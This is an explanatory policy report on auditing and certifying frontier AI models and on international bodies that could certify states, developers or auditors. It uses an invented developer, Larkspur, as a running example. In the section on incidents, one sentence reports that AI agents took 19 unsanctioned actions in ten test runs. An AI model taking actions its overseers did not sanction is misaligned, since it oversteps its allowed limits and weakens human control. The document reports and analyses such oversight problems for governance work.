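In Larkspur's case, Penhale could record a hash of Heron's weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. The hash for Heron 4.1 wouldn't match, so Penhale would mark the certificate as under review on the day of release. Penhale couldn't tell from the hash whether the change matters, and it would need a reliable way to confirm that customers are using the version the hash came from. These limitations don't justify leaving the old certificate in place.

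Suppose Penhale's software also makes 20 attempted attacks a day. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent on the first day and 94 per cent within two weeks. Real attackers will have had the same two weeks, so monitoring after release is a poor substitute for testing beforehand. It is worse still for a model whose weights Larkspur has published, because suspending the certificate doesn't retrieve the copies. Monitoring is most useful for finding changes that nobody reported and problems that nobody thought to test for.

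Findings should also expire after a fixed period even if the model hasn't changed, because attackers discover new ways around safeguards and auditors develop better tests. The EU's code generally requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are more frequent, but a version that lasted eight weeks could still be released and replaced between two of them.

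An expiry date only helps if people notice it. A foreign regulator with a PDF of the certificate on file would not know that Penhale had suspended it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker listing each company's policies, applicable rules, lead auditor and recent audit results. For Heron 4.1, an entry reading "changed on 3 August, not yet tested" would be more useful to a regulator than a valid certificate for Heron 4.

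The four methods work better together. Larkspur could have its change process audited every year, use change plans for narrow updates, and wait for a full audit before it releases a new model or gives an existing one more powerful tools. Penhale could monitor everything in between. The result for Heron 4.1 depends mostly on whether someone makes 300 attempts before release instead of 50. An auditor with good secret tests and enough computing power to run them overnight would therefore do more to keep certificates current than any rule about when they lapse.

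## Could an international body certify AI developers or accredit their auditors?

An international body could certify the governments that oversee AI developers, certify the developers themselves, or assess auditors whose reports several regulators agree to use. No international body does any of this for frontier AI yet. Shared auditors look like the most practical option in late 2026, because a few willing regulators could begin without a treaty and without waiting for the United States or China. But this option would offer the weakest guarantee, since each country would still decide how to respond to an unfavorable report.

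| Design | What it examines | Closest precedent | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body that certifies states | A government's laws and regulators | ICAO's audits, combined with the FAA's ratings | Other states, by restricting trade |
| A body that certifies developers | A company and its models | WHO's prequalification of medicines | Buyers and national regulators |
| A club of regulators | Auditors, who then examine companies | MDSAP, the shared audit for medical devices | Each member, under its own law |

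### Certifying governments

The most detailed proposal, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), is for states to create an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify each state's whole system of oversight. The paper calls this jurisdictional certification. Larkspur, the invented developer, would be licensed and inspected by its own government, and the IAIO would check that the government was doing this properly. The IAIO would not normally examine Larkspur itself.

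The idea borrows from ICAO, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audits how states oversee shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which assesses states' measures against money laundering. The IMO has no enforcement powers of its own, but states have reason to take its audits seriously because foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short.

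#### What a state would have to do

In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified state would have to license three things:

- **Frontier models.** Before training one, a developer would tell the regulator about its methods, data and hardware. The developer or an outside party would then test the model for risks to society.
- **Companies that train large models.** They would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
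- **Large data centres**, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would account for the chips they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

The data centre licence would give the regulator an independent check on how much training a developer declares.

The proposal gives 10²⁴ computing operations as an example threshold for frontier models. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of Illinois's. The researchers expected the number to change, and they would probably set it higher today.

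To certify a state, the IAIO would check that it had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The researchers suggest copying FATF, which judges states on 11 outcomes as well as on their rules. If the IAIO judged only rules, it could certify a state that had passed a good law but hired nobody to enforce it.

#### An optional inspection service

Many countries could not afford a regulator able to inspect an AI developer. The IAIO could do the technical work at their request, while the countries themselves imposed any penalties. This would pool scarce experts and help countries whose computer security is too weak to protect a developer's data.

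The IAIO would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be certifying a state's oversight after carrying out much of that oversight itself. Trager and colleagues even expect that such states might be cheaper to certify. They would give the two jobs to different parts of the organisation, but a separate inspection body would be safer, for the same reason that ISO's rules stop accreditors from selling certification.

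#### Enforcement through trade

Certified states could refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to those states. A study of international treaties found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

Governments could also make enforcing these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that stopped enforcing them would lose its own certificate. This would give each state a reason to help punish rule-breakers instead of leaving the burden to others, as states usually hope to do. But such an agreement would be harder to start, and if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

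Aviation is a weaker precedent than it seems for banning imports made with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating, Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States. The import ban would go much further, and it would be hard to enforce because a customs officer can't tell whether a carmaker used an uncertified model to write its braking software. So many companies now use AI to write software that a strict ban could affect a large share of world trade. Restricting the sale of access to uncertified models would be more realistic.

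As evidence that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But aircraft also became far more reliable over those 75 years, and compliance with FATF's rules doesn't show that money laundering has fallen.

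### Would the trade restrictions be legal?

Lawyers disagree about how far World Trade Organization (WTO) rules cover AI. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the restrictions would probably be lawful even if the rules apply. WTO members may restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. They may also take action they consider necessary for their essential security. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours requirements based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

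A restriction might still have to pass the WTO's "necessity test", which considers:

1. how important the protected interest is;
2. how much the restriction contributes to protecting it;
3. how far it restricts trade;
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

The researchers are confident that preventing serious harm from AI is important. They say the second and fourth points depend on how governments design the restrictions, but expect them to pass if they reduce the risks effectively.

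The fourth point looks like the hardest. Suppose Larkspur is based in an uncertified country but offers its model for testing, and the model passes. An importing state would have trouble explaining why it still needed a ban. The EU's air safety list partly avoids this problem because it can ban some of a country's airlines and admit others. The IAIO could similarly let individual developers from uncertified states qualify by accepting its inspectors. That would make the restrictions easier to defend, but it would also reduce the pressure on those states' governments.

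### Certifying developers directly

An international certifier would give foreign regulators evidence about AI companies themselves. Cost would not be the main obstacle. Auditing 20 developers once a year at AAL-2, the second of the four proposed assurance levels, would cost at least about $20 million a year in total.

Access would be much harder to arrange. Trager and colleagues think international inspectors at the most advanced companies would probably spread technical secrets, because the inspectors would need to know how the companies build their systems. This is their main reason for leaving inspections to each developer's government.

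People who favour direct inspection often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, those inspectors verify the declarations of states that don't have nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would instead have to start with the countries furthest ahead in AI, which have the most to hide and are best able to refuse inspection.

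A voluntary certificate would avoid some of this resistance, but developers would need a reason to want it. AI has no group of buyers like the UN agencies and donors that rely on WHO prequalification, although governments could form one by agreeing to buy only certified systems for sensitive public services.

### A club of regulators

Regulators could instead copy the medical device programme and jointly recognise auditors. Larkspur would then have one audit, and every member of the club would receive the report. The members would first have to agree on a core audit, a scale for grading faults and a list of each country's extra requirements.

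Regulators in different countries would not need identical AI laws, because they would share findings rather than decisions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes certification and assurance as the "unifying layer" between differing national rules. A developer can also sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so these regulators would often be asking about the same facts.

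Trager and colleagues acknowledge that aligned countries would be more willing to share information and trust one another's judgement, and they see clubs of such countries as compatible with a global body. However, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that a club may find it harder to attract other countries later. Giving outsiders an early role would help, and MDSAP's affiliate level offers a model. MDSAP does not give affiliates the full reports, but an AI version should.

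The club would still need a way to make developers take part, because otherwise a developer could submit only its safest product or not join at all. Canada drove much of the participation in MDSAP by making the audit compulsory for nearly all devices. One large market that required the shared AI audit might be enough. The EU is the obvious candidate, since its code of practice already calls for outside evaluators and its AI Office receives their reports.

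### One central body or several?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines how earlier international institutions fared. It discusses AI governance in general and takes no position on a particular design, but its arguments are directly relevant to certification.

A central body can have more influence. The WTO became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A single body is cheaper to take part in, which matters most to poor countries and civil society groups that can't send people to dozens of meetings. It can also prevent contradictory policies. For years, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, as substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals.

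The strongest argument against centralising is that international negotiations are slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38 per cent cut. New AI models arrive every few weeks, so even an eight-month negotiation over a test would be too slow. Ho and colleagues raise the same problem and suggest that a global body might need to work with faster groups of experts.

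Cihon, Maas and Kemp also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth. Strict rules deter countries from joining, while rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak. Negotiators removed most binding obligations from the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. Similarly, nearly every country could end up with a global AI certificate that achieves little.

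Having several bodies lets governments and companies choose the forum that suits them, either to get around a deadlock or to avoid strict rules. For certification, the avoidance of strict rules is probably the greater concern, because a developer that fails one audit could look for an easier one. The researchers concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than none, since it might block better efforts. They recommended watching whether existing institutions coordinated by themselves.

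It therefore makes sense to centralise only the functions that benefit most from it. One public register of audits and suspensions would help everyone. Test methods, however, need to change quickly, so a smaller technical group should write them.

### Which features would work for AI?

| Feature | Example | What made it work | Does AI have this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of regulators | ICAO's audits of states | Agreed minimum standards, and large markets that act on the results | Mostly no |
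| Shared audits | MDSAP | A common quality standard and makers that sell in several countries | Partly: the sales are international, but the standard sets no danger limits |
| Assessment before recognition | Joining PIC/S, the association of medicines inspectorates | Experienced inspectorates with similar rules | In a few countries |
| Limited scope | EU–US recognition of factory inspections, but not drug approvals | Factual findings that regulators could separate from judgements about risk | Yes |
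| Right to re-inspect | The same EU–US agreement | A factory that inspectors could visit again | Only if the developer keeps the audited version and gives access |
| Fast alerts | PIC/S warnings about dangerous medicines | Defects that inspectors or doctors could recognise | Partly |
| Suspension | Suspending one European inspectorate while still recognising the others | Other competent inspectorates, and markets that exporters needed | For auditors, if there are enough of them; hardly for a leading AI state |

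Limited scope is the easiest feature to copy. Securing the right to re-inspect would also be fairly cheap, since regulators could require developers to keep each audited version, with its settings and safeguards, for a year or two.

Faveri and colleagues refer to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. But regulators have not agreed how much help an AI model can give with a cyberattack or biological weapon before it is too much, or even how to measure that help. Until they do, an audit of a regulator could check whether it has staff and powers, but not whether it applies the right limits.

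Frequent trade in AI should help discourage developers from misleading regulators, because a developer that does so will probably want the same regulator's trust again within a couple of months. But most of the trade goes in one direction, so a country that only imports AI has little to withdraw if the other side breaks a commitment.

Accidents may be the biggest difference between aviation and AI. Airliner crashes are public knowledge, as are some AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an OECD monitor that found about 2,700 media-reported incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. Those counts depend on what journalists cover and include many cases of fraud and false information that have little to do with how a frontier developer tests its models.

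The most relevant incidents often become known only because an insider discloses them. In July 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten test runs (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). An alert system for AI would therefore need a duty to report near misses as well as harm.

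### Secrecy and national security

The IAIO would protect secrets by keeping international staff out of the most advanced companies. This would reassure governments but leave foreign regulators dependent on the developer's home authority. A regulator could deserve its IAIO certificate and still not understand a particular model, as the FAA's experience with the 737 MAX suggests.

Even writing the standards could reveal secrets. Suppose a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ to cover models of the same capability. But if the developer's government explained why it wanted the change, it could alert rivals to the discovery.

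Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the IAEA, which began accepting national intelligence about nuclear programmes after the discovery of hidden sites in Iraq. It let only a few staff see this intelligence, made them sign secrecy agreements and punished leaks. A state could also recommend an AI standard without giving the technical reason, though others might then be reluctant to adopt it. The researchers expect these measures to help but not to solve the problem fully.

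A club's central office would need to hold less secret information, because private auditors could keep sensitive material on the developer's premises. But the developer's government could still forbid sending a full report abroad. The club should agree in advance on a minimum set of findings that every member must receive, and an auditor that can't deliver them should not issue the certificate.

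The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which the proposal defines as everything except AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. This exclusion makes an agreement easier, but it would also let a government avoid certification for its most advanced project by bringing it under military control, while keeping a certificate for everything else.

### The United States and China

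ICAO and the IAEA benefit from some agreement among the great powers. All of them want safe air travel, and the countries with nuclear weapons want to stop others from getting them. Trager and colleagues see less common ground in AI, where one power might use an inspection body to learn about another's companies. They suggest keeping the leading states involved by reserving board seats for whichever countries are most advanced at the time, as the IAEA does, while still giving other countries a say.

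Their system of rewards may not work well for China. The researchers say in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving advanced chips, because governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons. So China could open its oversight system to foreign assessors, pass, and still not get the chips. It would have little reason to apply unless access to foreign customers alone was worth the trouble.

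The United States could refuse to participate. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. An import ban would not easily change the US position, because the importing countries would lose access to many of the leading models.

American agencies join international schemes that save them work or help American exporters. The FDA helped found the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) and joined the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). A similar scheme that replaced several foreign audits of AI developers with one might appeal to American developers, and through them to the government, more than a treaty would.

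Rival certification systems are also a risk. According to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include beneficial, safe and fair AI. The organization doesn't certify developers, but if it or a Western group of countries later did, each bloc might accept only its own certificates. Joint tests of a few models would be a modest way to keep it possible for the blocs to recognize each other's certificates later.

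### Open-weight models

None of the three designs can do much once a developer has published a model's weights. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so refusing chips to a country would not stop people there from using a copy. An import ban would not stop them either, because anyone can download the weights.

Certifying states would help most before a model's weights are published, because a certified government could require tests and refuse permission for the release. Ho and colleagues point out that it is difficult to decide which models need such control, because frontier models soon become outdated and widely available. A body that kept its old thresholds would gradually end up overseeing thousands of ordinary developers.

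Open weights make outside testing easier. Regulators in a club could divide up the tests on a published model without asking its developer for access, and repeat one another's work on the same file. For such a model, a warning would be more useful than a certificate, because hospitals, companies and cloud providers would learn which model is dangerous and why, even if nobody could recall the model.

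### How many regulators could take part?

Most countries aren't ready to be full members of any of these schemes. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction in the study outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

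The researchers also found that almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. A body without that power could contribute tests to a club, but another authority would have to use the results. Only five jurisdictions had more than one provision in each of the four areas.

The World Internet Conference used public information up to the end of August 2026 to assess whether 24 countries had "relatively stable arrangements" in several areas.

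| Capacity | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation methods | More than half |
| Independent verification and continuing compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, and auditing their safety | Less than 40% |
| Recognising foreign certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders | Less than 30% |
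| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

Less than 30 per cent of the 24 countries surveyed is at most seven countries. Fewer may be able to recognise foreign AI certificates, because the survey groups that ability with dispute resolution and enforcement. The worldwide share is probably also lower, because 13 of the 24 countries are high-income. However, the survey used public documents, so it could have missed capable people working inside ministries.

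The two surveys use different samples and measures, so their figures can't be combined into one count. As a rough guess, five to ten authorities could participate fully in a club now. That is enough to start a club, since MDSAP began with five, but far too few for the IAIO, unless many states used its inspection service or needed only a simple system because nobody trains frontier models on their territory.

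Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps at home before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit. A country hoping to join a club could make a good start by giving one authority the power to demand an audit report, ask questions about it and restrict a model's use if the answers are poor.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Governments took a small step on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the signers, who include the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations signed as well, and others can still join.

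*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. The companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call was too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it creates no body to recognise auditors.

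The call could still be a starting point for a club. Two leading developers have accepted the idea of outside testing, as have governments that might use the results. Those governments could ask what "where appropriate" means, choose a first set of auditors and agree on who receives an alert. Britain, which is not listed as a signer but has one of the most experienced testing institutes, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

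On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries for something broader, a global framework for managing AI risks backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither the UN's existing scientific panel on AI nor its Global Dialogue on AI Governance inspects developers or regulators. The panel published a preliminary report in July, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva that month.

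Governments might agree on a framework within a year, but building the competence to carry out inspections takes much longer. Trager and colleagues allowed six months for settling the structure of the IAIO, and noted that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944. However, those governments already had aircraft and officials who knew how to inspect them. PIC/S gives a medicines regulator up to six years to demonstrate its competence.
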